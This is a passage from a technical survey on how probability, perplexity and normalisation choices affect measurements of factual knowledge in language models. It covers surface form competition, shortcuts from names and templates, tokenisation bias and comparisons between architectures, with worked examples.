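With the original template, BERT ranks Intel first by a wide margin. Averaging all three wordings puts Microsoft first, but averaging only the first two would leave Intel ahead, so the result depends on which paraphrases the researcher includes. Averaging log probabilities also greatly lowers an answer's score if even one wording makes it very improbable, so a single bad paraphrase can hide a fact the model has stored.

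On LAMA, choosing the best single prompt for each relation raised the accuracy of the smaller BERT model from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining prompts raised it to 39.6%. Jiang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows. But they chose and weighted the prompts by how well they worked on other facts from the same relations, which favours prompts that make common answers more likely.

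Cao and colleagues found that, for the relation between people and the cities where they worked, the template "x used to work in y" gave 11.0% accuracy, while "x was born in y" gave 40.3%. The second template expresses a different fact, but when its subject is removed, the model's preferred answers match the test set's answers much better. Across three sets of prompts, accuracy rose as this match improved.

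A safer procedure is to write the paraphrases in advance, check that they mean the same thing, and weight them equally. Even then, averaging removes only the effects of differences between the paraphrases. If they are all in short encyclopaedic prose, the average still favours facts that appeared in that style in the training data. This matters because, for Chang and colleagues' planted facts, an answer was more probable in the sentence the model had trained on than in a paraphrase.

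### Several names for one answer

The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1. If a model divides probability between "computer" and "PC", each gets less than it would if the other did not exist. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is one particular wording of an answer. In their example, a question about the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

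Their remedy, domain conditional PMI, divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short, generic prompt:

$$\text{PMI}_{\text{DC}}(x, y) = \ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The score is a form of information gain that compares an answer's probability after the question with its base rate, which is its probability after a generic prompt. For one set of common-sense questions, the generic prompt was just "? the answer is:". A rare wording such as "U.S. of A." has a low probability after both the question and the generic prompt, so the effect of its rarity largely cancels out.

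Holtzman and colleagues compared this score with raw probability, the average log-probability per token and other methods on 16 multiple-choice tests. The score came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 86.7% of the tests, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. With the largest GPT-3 model, using it instead of raw probability raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the ARC Easy science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which makes a high base rate a useful clue.

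They attribute the gains to reduced competition and tested this explanation on questions about cause and effect. A model normally chooses between endings such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". They reversed the sentences so that each option came first and the model always scored the same ending, "the bar closed". With only one string to score, alternative wordings of the options can't compete. If competition had been lowering accuracy with raw probabilities, reversing the sentences should have raised it, but it rose for only four of the eight models. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have hidden a benefit. The test is therefore weak evidence that competition explains the gains.

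Dividing by a base rate doesn't add together the probabilities of an answer's different names, either. In a made-up example, a model is asked what most office workers wrote letters on in 2000, and it gives "computer" 0.25, "PC" 0.20 and "typewriter" 0.30. The two names for a computer total 0.45, but "typewriter" still ranks above "computer". If the base rates are 0.05 for "computer" and 0.02 for "typewriter", domain conditional PMI ranks "typewriter" first by an even wider margin.

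### When competition can change the result

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could matter at all. Let $L$ be the listed options, $\hat{y}$ the most probable one and $y_2$ the runner-up. Any probability that alternative names have taken must come from what the model gives to text outside the list. Competition can't change the winner if

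$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x) \;<\; P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. In the typewriter example, the two options differ by 0.05 and leave 0.45 unaccounted for, so the test can't rule out competition. The bound is probably less useful for open completions such as "The capital of Uganda is", where much of the remaining probability may go to other cities or to phrases such as "a large city". But it doesn't require a list of synonyms, so it is an easy way to find the facts that don't need one.

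Listing the options in the prompt makes a model put more of its probability on them. With lettered options and one worked example, the total came close to 100% for all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. If competition from other wordings had been holding accuracy down, accuracy should have risen too. It did for the two most capable instruction-tuned models. But the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and a small GPT-3 model, both trained only to predict text, were most accurate when they put the least probability on the options. On the common-sense questions, the rank correlation between total probability and accuracy was −0.91 for OPT and −0.88 for the small GPT-3 model.

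These results make sense if the options' total probability mainly shows whether a model has understood the format of the question. On a broad exam-style test with no worked examples, adding the question itself to the prompt raised that total by only 3 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by 12. Knowledge affected how the models divided the probability among the options. Domain conditional PMI helped whenever the prompt did not list the options, but it usually lowered the strongest models' accuracy when the prompt listed them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend it for models trained only to predict text, with the options left out of the prompt, but not for instruction-tuned models.

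### Adding up the names

A more direct control is to list the names of each answer and add their probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{z \in G} P(z \mid x)$$

where $G$ is the set of names. KaRR does this, as mentioned earlier. For the made-up example, it gives the computer 0.45 and the typewriter 0.30, so the ranking now matches what the model favours.

Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the full set of equivalent names is rarely known. Gathering many names for the right answer and only one for each wrong answer also biases the test in favour of the right one. Some names overlap. The probability of "New York" already includes every continuation that goes on to "New York City", so adding both counts part of the probability twice. Other names are ambiguous. "Georgia" could be the country or the US state, and the sum doesn't separate the two. Adding up names also doesn't correct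 for the base rate, because a popular answer is still popular when all its names are combined.

### Guessing from a name

Petroni and colleagues asked BERT-large to complete "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in". Its top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with log-probabilities between −1.8 and −2.5. Conti was born in Florence, which tied with Rome for first. An Italian-sounding name is enough to explain this pattern. Information gain doesn't remove this effect, because the clue comes from the subject.

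Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that such guesses raise scores on LAMA. BERT got the native language of Jean Marais right, as his name would suggest, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed two kinds of question from LAMA:

1. Questions whose subject contains the answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
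2. Questions about people whose names suggest the answer. The researchers asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", once for each part of the name. If the right answer was among the top three for any part, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

The smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. It is unlikely that the deleted questions were simply easier, because Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a numerical representation of the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the name, and its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after filtering. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists drops of 6.1 to 9.1 percentage points on LAMA's largest collection for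 six models that had received extra factual training.

Filtering deletes facts that the model may have stored, since a model can have learned that Marais spoke French even though his name suggests it. It also misses clues that the questions to BERT don't reveal, such as a company name that sounds Japanese. And since the filter relies on BERT's associations, other names may give away the answer to a different model.

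### Guessing from the template

A template can suggest an answer even without a subject. Cao and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 relations as LAMA's largest collection, but made each answer within a relation correct equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still covered 52% of the questions on average, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 7.8%. In over half the relations, the distribution of BERT's predictions with the subject hidden correlated at more than 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was shown.

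Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT's earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fitted the test set. That fit explains much but not all of the original score. In the balanced test, always giving the most common answer would have scored only 1.7%, so BERT's 16.5% must depend heavily on the subject. Some of that score may come from telling names, since balancing the answers does not remove their effect.

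### Telling recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, combined several of these controls. Their method sorts a model's answers by three tests:

1. Does the model complete the prompt with the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace?
2. Is the answer among its top three for at least five paraphrases? If not, they treat it as a random guess.
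3. Could the answer come from a shortcut? They check for words shared by the subject and the answer, for telling names, and for answers that the template favours by itself. They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised the fact.

An answer counts as recall only if it is correct and passes all three tests. To collect clear examples of shortcuts, the researchers put invented people into the templates. No model can have memorised an invented person's birthplace, so a consistent answer must come from the name or the template. They found 8,352 such pairs of prompt and answer for GPT-2 XL. A model can therefore make the same guess for every paraphrase, so consistent answers alone don't show that it has stored a fact.

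Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that researchers often use to study where models store knowledge. GPT-2 XL had completed all of them correctly, but it probably relied on shortcuts for 510, and 365 concerned subjects with so few page views that the model had probably not memorised them. Recall depended strongly on the models' middle layers, while shortcuts and guesses depended more on late layers at the final word of the prompt. The method leaves many answers unclassified because it sets strict thresholds to find clear examples.

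Invented names could also provide a better base rate for likelihood scores. Suppose, using made-up figures, that Florence has an average probability of 0.005 as a birthplace across all names and 0.15 across invented Italian names. Its log-probability of −1.8 for Conti is then 3.5 nats above the general base rate but only 0.1 nats above the Italian one, so nearly all the apparent knowledge of Conti's birthplace could come from his name. The comparison works only if the invented names suggest Italy as strongly as Conti's does, and it would also hide partial knowledge. A model that had learned from its training text that Conti was an Italian composer, but not which city he came from, would score much the same as one whose training text never mentioned him.

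## Tokenisation: how splitting a name changes its score

An answer's score depends on how many tokens the name takes up, so it can change even when the fact, the wording and the name stay the same. In the earlier made-up example, a model gives "Kampala" a probability of 0.285 after "The capital of Uganda is". If the tokeniser keeps the name whole, the perplexity of the answer span is 1/0.285, or 3.51. If it splits the name into "Kam" and "pala", the perplexity is 1.87. The probability of "Kampala" is the same in both cases, but the lower perplexity makes the split name look much better known.

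A span with probability $p$ and $n$ tokens has a perplexity of $p^{-1/n}$. With four tokens, the same probability of 0.285 would give a perplexity of 1.37, close to the minimum of 1.

### Why the later pieces are easy

In the two-token version, "Kam" has a probability of 0.30 and "pala" has 0.95. Few words begin with "Kam", so predicting "pala" after it mostly requires knowledge of Kampala's spelling. A model with no knowledge of Uganda might give "Kam" a probability of only 0.001 and still give "pala" 0.95. Its perplexity on the answer would be 32, compared with 1,053 if the name were a single token.

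Many researchers nevertheless divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, does this to reduce bias towards shorter or longer answers. Its score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "Kampala" this would be 0.53, nearly twice the probability that the model would write the name. *Inside-Out* (2025) computes both the plain and the normalised probability, and in its Volvo example normalising reverses a ranking.

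### Four scores for the same answers

The usual argument for normalising is that the plain sum favours short answers. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out that every additional token lowers the log-likelihood. Researchers can divide the sum by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, and the choice can change how the answers rank. The table scores three possible completions of "The capital of Uganda is". The probabilities and splits are made up, and the lengths exclude the space before each name.

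| | Kampala | Entebbe | Fort Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Characters (and bytes) | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Probability | 0.285 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −1.26 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| Log-likelihood per token | −0.63 | −0.92 | −0.54 |
| Log-likelihood per character | −0.179 | −0.131 | −0.146 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.189 | 0.211 |

The plain sum ranks Entebbe first and Fort Portal last. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order. Dividing by the number of characters puts Entebbe first again but moves Fort Portal ahead of Kampala, because Fort Portal is a longer name.

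**Log-likelihood** is the only one of these scores that ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. It can also compare the same answer in two models with different tokenisers, since both sums estimate the probability of the same string. It is less suitable for judging which of two facts a model knows better when one answer is short and the other long, because a long name has more places where the model could have continued differently. Masked models need the pseudo-log-likelihood instead.

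**Log-likelihood per token** gives the same ranking as the summed log-likelihood when the answers have the same number of tokens, or when a study follows one answer through the training of one model. It is safe in those cases, but not for comparing models with different tokenisers. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that two models can give every string the same likelihood and still get different scores per token.

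**Log-likelihood per character** does not depend directly on the number of tokens, so it can compare models with different tokenisers on texts of different lengths. Dividing by length matters only when a study ranks or averages over answers of different lengths, because a single answer has the same number of characters for every model.

**Bits per byte** does nearly the same job:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 \text{PPL}$$

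*Evalita-LLM* (2025) explains that most characters in English take one byte, so dividing by bytes gives almost the same result as dividing by characters. The results differ more in other scripts. The Russian name for Moscow, for example, has six letters but takes twelve bytes in UTF-8, so its bits per byte are half its bits per character. Bits per byte is therefore good for comparing models on the same text, but not for comparing how well one model knows facts in Russian and in English.

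None of these divisors fully removes the effect of length. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) plotted scores against length for HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best ending for a short passage. The total log-likelihood fell as the texts got longer, and the score per byte was still correlated with length. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, reports that normalising by tokens or by characters makes little difference when answers are fairly long or similar in length. This may not hold for tests of facts, because their answers are often names of one to four tokens.

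Information gain handles the easy pieces better. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists it among the normalisations as mutual information. Suppose that after a prompt that names no country, "Kam" has a probability of 0.001 and "pala" again has 0.95. The gain is then ln(0.30/0.001), or 5.7 nats. All of it comes from "Kam", because "pala" is equally predictable with and without Uganda. No division is needed, but the gain still has the limits described earlier.

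### When the split changes the probability itself

So far, the probability of "Kampala" has stayed at 0.285 however the tokeniser splits it. In a real model, the split can change that probability too, and summing the tokens' log-probabilities doesn't correct for that change.

The effect of splitting a word on its score is hard to measure. Comparing single-token words with split words isn't a fair test, because tokeniser vocabularies are built largely from frequent strings. A model would assign "hello" a higher probability than "appoggiatura" under any tokeniser. Scoring one word under two different splits doesn't work either, since the model was trained on only one of them. Training a second model without that token in its vocabulary would be a fair test, but doing this for thousands of words would cost far too much.

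Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, avoid this problem with a method that needs only one model. Most tokenisers build their vocabularies one token at a time. Byte-pair encoding, the most common method, starts from single characters or bytes, joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats. WordPiece, which BERT uses, instead gives priority to pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Both methods produce a ranked list of tokens, which the developer cuts off at a round number, such as 32,000.

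The candidates at positions 31,990 and 32,010 should be very similar, but only the first becomes a token. If log-probability drops suddenly at the cutoff between them, the split is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students just above and below a pass mark.

Lesci and colleagues built a tokeniser with 320,000 entries, so that they knew what would have come next, and cut it down. After training a model, they measured the average log-probability $Y_v$ of each candidate's characters over the places where it appeared in held-out text. They then fitted

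$$Y_v = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{k_v}{1000} + \psi\,W_v + \eta_v$$

to the candidates in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. Here $k_v$ is the candidate's position in the list, $W_v$ is 1 if it is a token and 0 if not, and $\eta_v$ is what remains unexplained. The term with $\beta$ allows for the gradual decline down the list, and $\psi$ is the size of the jump. They left out candidates that were part of a longer token, such as "he" in "hello".

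In a model with 57 million parameters (excluding its embeddings, the numbers that represent each token), strings that were single tokens had an average log-probability of −7.72. If the tokeniser had split them, the estimated average would have been −10.60. That is a drop of 2.88 nats, which makes a string about 17 times less probable. The effect was 2.51 nats with WordPiece, and around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, in models with 340 million and 850 million parameters.

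Two limiting cases help to interpret these numbers. A perfect model would show no effect of tokenisation. A tokeniser turns each text into exactly one sequence of tokens, so a model that has learned the true probability of every sequence has also learned the true probability of every text, whatever the tokens are. The effect is therefore a sign of imperfect learning. A model that has learned nothing gives each of $V$ tokens a probability of $1/V$, so a one-token string gets $1/V$ and a two-token string gets $1/V^2$. The gap in log probability is $\ln V$, or 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000.

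The effect fell sharply from 10.4 nats in the first 2,000 steps of training, then grew slowly until the end. It differed little between the models with 340 million and 850 million parameters. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it may persist in larger models, though a perfect model wouldn't have it, and we can't infer from these results how large it would be in a model a thousand times larger. The effect was weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000, perhaps because the strings near that cutoff are more common and so the model gets more practice with them.

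The estimate was stable for windows with at least 1,000 candidates on each side and for more flexible curves, so the jump seems reliable. Applying it to facts is less certain, because the figures are averages over all contexts, and most contexts don't give the answer away as "The capital of Uganda is" does. The models were also all trained on English text, and many of the strings near the cutoff are presumably not names.

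This effect and the averaging effect work in opposite directions. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.285 as one token, and splitting it in two adds 1 nat of surprisal. The probability drops to 0.105, but the perplexity also falls, from 3.51 to 3.09, because the surprisal is averaged over two tokens. The split name would look slightly better known even though the model had become less than half as likely to write it. If the split added 2.88 nats, the perplexity would rise to 7.9. Splitting a name in two lowers its perplexity whenever the split adds less surprisal than the whole name had, so the net error can be in either direction.

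The lower probability of a split name is also more than a measurement error, because the model is less likely to write the name and may have learned less about it, as the very small LLaMA models did when their tokeniser split years into digits. Lesci and colleagues' method can't separate a fact that the model failed to store from one that it stored but is less able to write.

### Where a word ends

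Adding up the scores of a word's tokens gives the score of that string of tokens, which is not quite the same as the score of the word. Most current tokenisers attach the space to the front of a word, so "Kampala" in mid-sentence is split into " Kam" and "pala". Neither token marks the end of the word, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that the text continues with those letters, including cases where more letters follow.

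Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the usual calculation can never make "matron" more probable than "mat", although "matron" makes far more sense. The oddness of "mat" instead lowers the probability of the next word, "in", because "ron" is very likely to follow " mat". Because the probability of "mat" includes that of "matron", the probabilities of all words can add up to more than 1.

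The same effect can spoil a test of facts. Suppose a tokeniser has " Niger" and "ia" as tokens. After "Abuja is the capital of", a model gives " Niger" a probability of 0.90 and then "ia" 0.98 (both made up). The usual calculation multiplies the token probabilities, which gives Niger 0.90 and Nigeria 0.88, so ranking the names by score would count the model's answer as wrong.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the correction, and Oh and Schuler independently proposed the same one. For a word $w$ with tokens $\mathbf{s}_w$ after a context $c$,

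$$p(w \mid c) = p(\mathbf{s}_w \mid c) \times \frac{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c, \mathbf{s}_w)}{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c)}$$

where $B$ contains every token that starts a new word, and the end of the text. The top of the fraction is the probability that the word stops there. The bottom is the probability that the previous word had stopped, which is close to 1 after "of". If the remaining 0.02 after " Niger" all goes to tokens in $B$, Niger's probability becomes 0.90 × 0.02, or 0.018, and Nigeria stays near 0.88. The correction needs no extra pass through the model. Tokenisers that mark the ends of words instead mostly don't need it.

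For answers at the end of a sentence, $B$ must include the full stop. Oh and Schuler's version counts only tokens that begin with a space, and they expect the correction to matter most where punctuation is likely to come next. Applied to "The capital of Uganda is Kampala.", their version could give the right answer a low probability merely because a full stop is more likely than a space after it. A simpler remedy is to score the whole statement with its full stop, as in Wiland and colleagues' Uganda example. The full stop would be very improbable after " Niger", which would lower the total for Niger even without the correction. The correction shifts probability from one word to the next and hardly changes the total for a whole text.

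Both papers tested the correction on how long people take to read each word, not on facts. Pimentel and Meister found that corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly better, while Oh and Schuler found that they predicted them slightly worse. Oh and Schuler suspect that the two analyses differed in which other predictors they included. These small changes are averages over ordinary words, so the error could still be large for a pair like Niger and Nigeria.

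The space before the answer can cause a much larger error. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". It gave " one" a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005. In training, the space had nearly always been attached to the word after it, so the model gave a low probability to an ordinary word following a separate space. The space therefore belongs at the start of the answer, and a researcher who instead leaves it after "The capital of Uganda is" could wrongly conclude that a model has not learned that the capital is Kampala.

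### Other ways to split the same name

A model can also write "Kampala" as "K", "amp" and "ala", or letter by letter. These sequences spell the same name, so the full probability of the string $x$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(x) = \sum_{\mathbf{t} \,\to\, x} P(\mathbf{t})$$

where $\mathbf{t} \to x$ means that the tokens $\mathbf{t}$ spell $x$. Scoring only the tokeniser's default split gives a lower bound.

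The number of ways to split a text grows exponentially with its length. Even "Hello, world" has 78 splits under GPT-2's vocabulary, although nearly all the probability goes to the default one. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum over splits by sampling them from the model. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, including the other splits usually lowered the bits per character by less than 0.5%. The largest reduction was 2%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches.

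That average mostly reflects common words, which are the least affected. In GPT-2's scores on Wikipedia, the default split had more than 99.9% of the estimated probability for 90% of words. It had less than half for 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and the name "Pugong". If a name's default split has half of its total probability, ignoring the other splits lowers its log-probability by 0.69 nats. Researchers can probably ignore this difference when studying capitals, but probably shouldn't when studying obscure people or species.

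Vieira and colleagues developed a faster approximation that keeps only the most probable splits as it moves through the text. On a short sample of Wikipedia text, it gave clearly lower bits per byte than the default split for all four models they tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They report that the default was often not the most likely split. Their method also solves the stray-space problem, because it considers every sequence of tokens that begins with the characters of the prompt.

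### Tests that allow only one token

Testing only single-token answers, as LAMA does, avoids these problems but excludes many names. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 UN member countries. The tokeniser of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of them. BERT's splits 32% in the version that distinguishes capital letters and 27% in the version that doesn't. For example, "Togo" is one token in lower case but two, "To" and "go", when capitalised.

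If answers must be single tokens, RoBERTa's tokeniser would rule out 90% of LAMA's capital-city questions and all of its musical-instrument questions. The average loss across relations is 63%. A fair comparison of several models can use only the answers that every tokeniser keeps whole, which leaves even fewer. Because frequent strings are more likely to become single tokens, the remaining facts also tend to have common answers.

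Scoring only the first token lets a test include facts with longer answers, but it also gives credit for vague guesses. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019) tested models by whether the first token they produced was correct. GPT-2 continued "Paris Hilton was born in" with "New", which counted as correct because the answer was New York City. But it also continued "Bob Dylan was born in" with "New", and the answer there was Duluth. Its correct token for Hilton is therefore weak evidence that it knew where she was born.

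### Good perplexity from "unknown word"

Older language models had a cruder form of the same problem. They used a fixed list of whole words and replaced everything else with a single "unknown" token, which affected names most. *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a sentence about Kanye West in which his profession, his wife, his album and its release date are all "unknown". A model could get good perplexity on such text by predicting that a name would come next, without predicting which name.

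Their remedy was unknown-penalised perplexity, which *Barack's Wife Hillary* traces back to work by Joerg Ueberla in 1994. It divides the probability of "unknown" evenly among all the words that the token stands for:

$$P_{\text{UPP}}(\text{unknown}) = \frac{P(\text{unknown})}{|U|}$$

where $U$ is the set of those words. Ahn and colleagues' collection of film actors' biographies had about 78,000 distinct words. With a vocabulary of 10,000, each unknown word stands for one of 68,000 possibilities, which adds 11.1 nats to its surprisal. They trained the same kind of model with four vocabulary sizes:

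| Words in vocabulary | Ordinary perplexity | Unknown-penalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27.5 | 118.3 |
| 10,000 | 39.4 | 107.0 |
| 20,000 | 59.3 | 108.3 |
| 40,000 | 86.4 | 116.9 |

The model that could write the fewest names looked three times as good by ordinary perplexity as the one that could write the most. The penalty removes nearly all of this difference. It can also change which model scores better. *Barack's Wife Hillary* compared a standard model with one that could copy names from a database. The standard model had a slightly lower ordinary perplexity (74.8 against 76.1), but with the penalty, the copying model's was clearly lower (144.0 against 165.8).

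Dividing evenly is a rough assumption, since some unknown words are far more likely than others in a given sentence. Current tokenisers avoid the problem because they can fall back on single characters or bytes, so a model has to spell out every name. But "unknown" and "pala" both improve perplexity because they are easy to predict at the right point in a sentence, and predicting either one doesn't show that the model could have predicted the right name.

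### Long names and rare names

Rare names tend to be split into more tokens, because tokenisers keep frequent strings whole. If a model does badly on names with many tokens, the cause could be the split or the names' rarity in its training data.

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether a model can recover a full name from its internal representation at the name's last token, such as "t" in "Mand-el-bro-t". They trained a single extra input vector that prompts the model to write out the name from that representation alone. The names came from news text; 87% had two or more tokens, and the median was three. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, compared with at most 9% of random three-token sequences.

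Morand and colleagues then grouped the names by number of tokens and by how often they appeared in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. Frequency mattered more than the number of tokens, although the two were correlated. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why names with many tokens are hard for a model. But the experiment tested whether a model can recover a name it has just read, which is easier than supplying the name as the answer to a question. It also doesn't rule out that the split affects names that are equally frequent.

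Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) argue in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* that splitting words affects a model's performance. They gave each question a penalty for its split words, and checked whether the questions a model got wrong had higher penalties than those it got right. Their most successful penalty is higher when a split word's pieces are improbable in context. With the best ways of combining the words' penalties, the difference was statistically significant in 17 of 28 model-task pairs, when chance alone would produce one or two.

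On geography questions, the difference was very clear for Phi, Mistral and Qwen models but not for Llama. With a plain count of split words, the Llama result was even reversed, with more split words in the questions it answered correctly. Pawar and colleagues describe bad tokenisation as only a weak cause of errors and their result as a correlation. Even this may overstate the effect of tokenisation, because the penalty uses the model's own probabilities. A rare place name therefore raises the penalty both by being split and by being unexpected, and the tests don't control for how often the name appeared in training.

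The two studies are compatible with Lesci and colleagues' results. From France to Mandelbrot, frequency varies so much that it can easily outweigh a loss of 1 nat from splitting a name. At the vocabulary cutoff, frequency is nearly constant, so the effect of the split becomes visible. The regression on corpus counts described earlier could also include the number of tokens in the answer, but the estimate would be unreliable if nearly all the names with many tokens were also rare. Choosing facts that break this pattern would help, such as facts about rarely mentioned people whose surnames are ordinary words and well-known places whose names the tokeniser splits.

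## Comparing models with different architectures and training

Two models that share a tokeniser split "Kampala" in the same way, but one may still predict it better for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of Uganda. It may be better at copying from earlier text, it may be less overconfident, or it may not have had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Four architectures, one encyclopaedia

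*From Data to Knowledge* comes close to a fair comparison of architectures. The researchers trained eight models from scratch on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with GPT-2's tokeniser and the same training settings. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, which use attention to access any earlier token directly. xLSTM and Mamba2 compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Each architecture had a small version with roughly 200 million parameters and a medium one with roughly 400 million.

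The researchers tested the models on BEAR. For each fact, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the answer under any known alias. The table shows accuracy separately for facts above and below a threshold of 1,024 such sentences. The last column gives perplexity on a sample of the Pile, most of which is unlike Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All facts | Under 1,024 sentences | 1,024 or more | Pile perplexity |
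|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 209 | 28.0% | 26.2% | 83.4% | 14,389 |
| Llama, small | 208 | 31.0% | 29.1% | 88.7% | 65,060 |
| xLSTM, small | 247 | 28.1% | 26.4% | 79.4% | 967 |
| Mamba2, small | 172 | 28.6% | 26.8% | 82.2% | 1,295 |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 | 30.4% | 28.6% | 87.5% | 17,984 |
| Llama, medium | 360 | 34.4% | 32.7% | 85.4% | 216,732 |
| xLSTM, medium | 406 | 30.7% | 29.0% | 82.2% | 890 |
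| Mamba2, medium | 432 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 81.4% | 1,117 |

Llama got the most facts right at both sizes but had by far the worst perplexity on the Pile. Ranking the medium models by that perplexity would put xLSTM first and Llama last. This is an extreme case, because the models were trained only on Wikipedia, and Llama may well have had the lowest perplexity there. On LAMBADA, a set of story passages with the last word missing, the medium Llama model had the lowest perplexity (508), but Mamba2, which came second on BEAR, had the highest (1,595).

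To summarise how quickly each model learns, the researchers fitted a curve for the probability $F$ of a correct answer after $x$ sentences that mention the subject and answer together:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ is the error that remains however often the fact appears, and $x_0$ is the further error when it never appears. Both are the same for all models, while each model has its own $\alpha$. The fit gave $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, so a model still has a 12% chance of answering correctly when no sentence matches the fact. Random guessing on BEAR is correct 4.7% of the time. The difference probably comes from educated guesses and from sentences that the count missed.

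A higher $\alpha$ means the model learns more from each sentence. Values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 to 0.120 for the medium Llama. Each doubling of $1+x$ therefore removes 5.7% of the remaining errors for the small GPT-2 and 8.0% for the medium Llama.

The curve fits common facts badly. The medium Llama's actual accuracy on the most common facts is 85.4%, but the curve predicts 62% at 1,023 sentences and reaches 85.4% only at about three million. So $\alpha$ mainly describes how well a model learns rarer facts, which make up about 97% of the test.

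Llama's lead may also depend on the training settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The models in *From Data to Knowledge* are larger, but they were all trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited Llama better than the other designs. With only one result per model, differences between models as small as 28.0% against 28.1% can't be distinguished from chance.

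### Does size help with rare facts or common ones?

In *From Data to Knowledge*, the medium models beat the small ones by 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points on facts that appear in fewer than 1,024 sentences. On the most common facts, two architectures improved with size and two got worse. The researchers conclude that size mainly helps with rarer facts. This seems to contradict Gottesman and colleagues' earlier result, in which larger models improved mainly on facts with at least 100 shared passages.

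The two studies use different thresholds for rare and common facts. A fact with 500 matching sentences is rare in one study, while a fact with 500 matching passages is common in the other. The counts aren't equivalent either, since a passage is longer than a sentence and Gottesman and colleagues also counted pronouns and descriptions. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models in *From Data to Knowledge* also did better on facts with 128 matching sentences or fewer.

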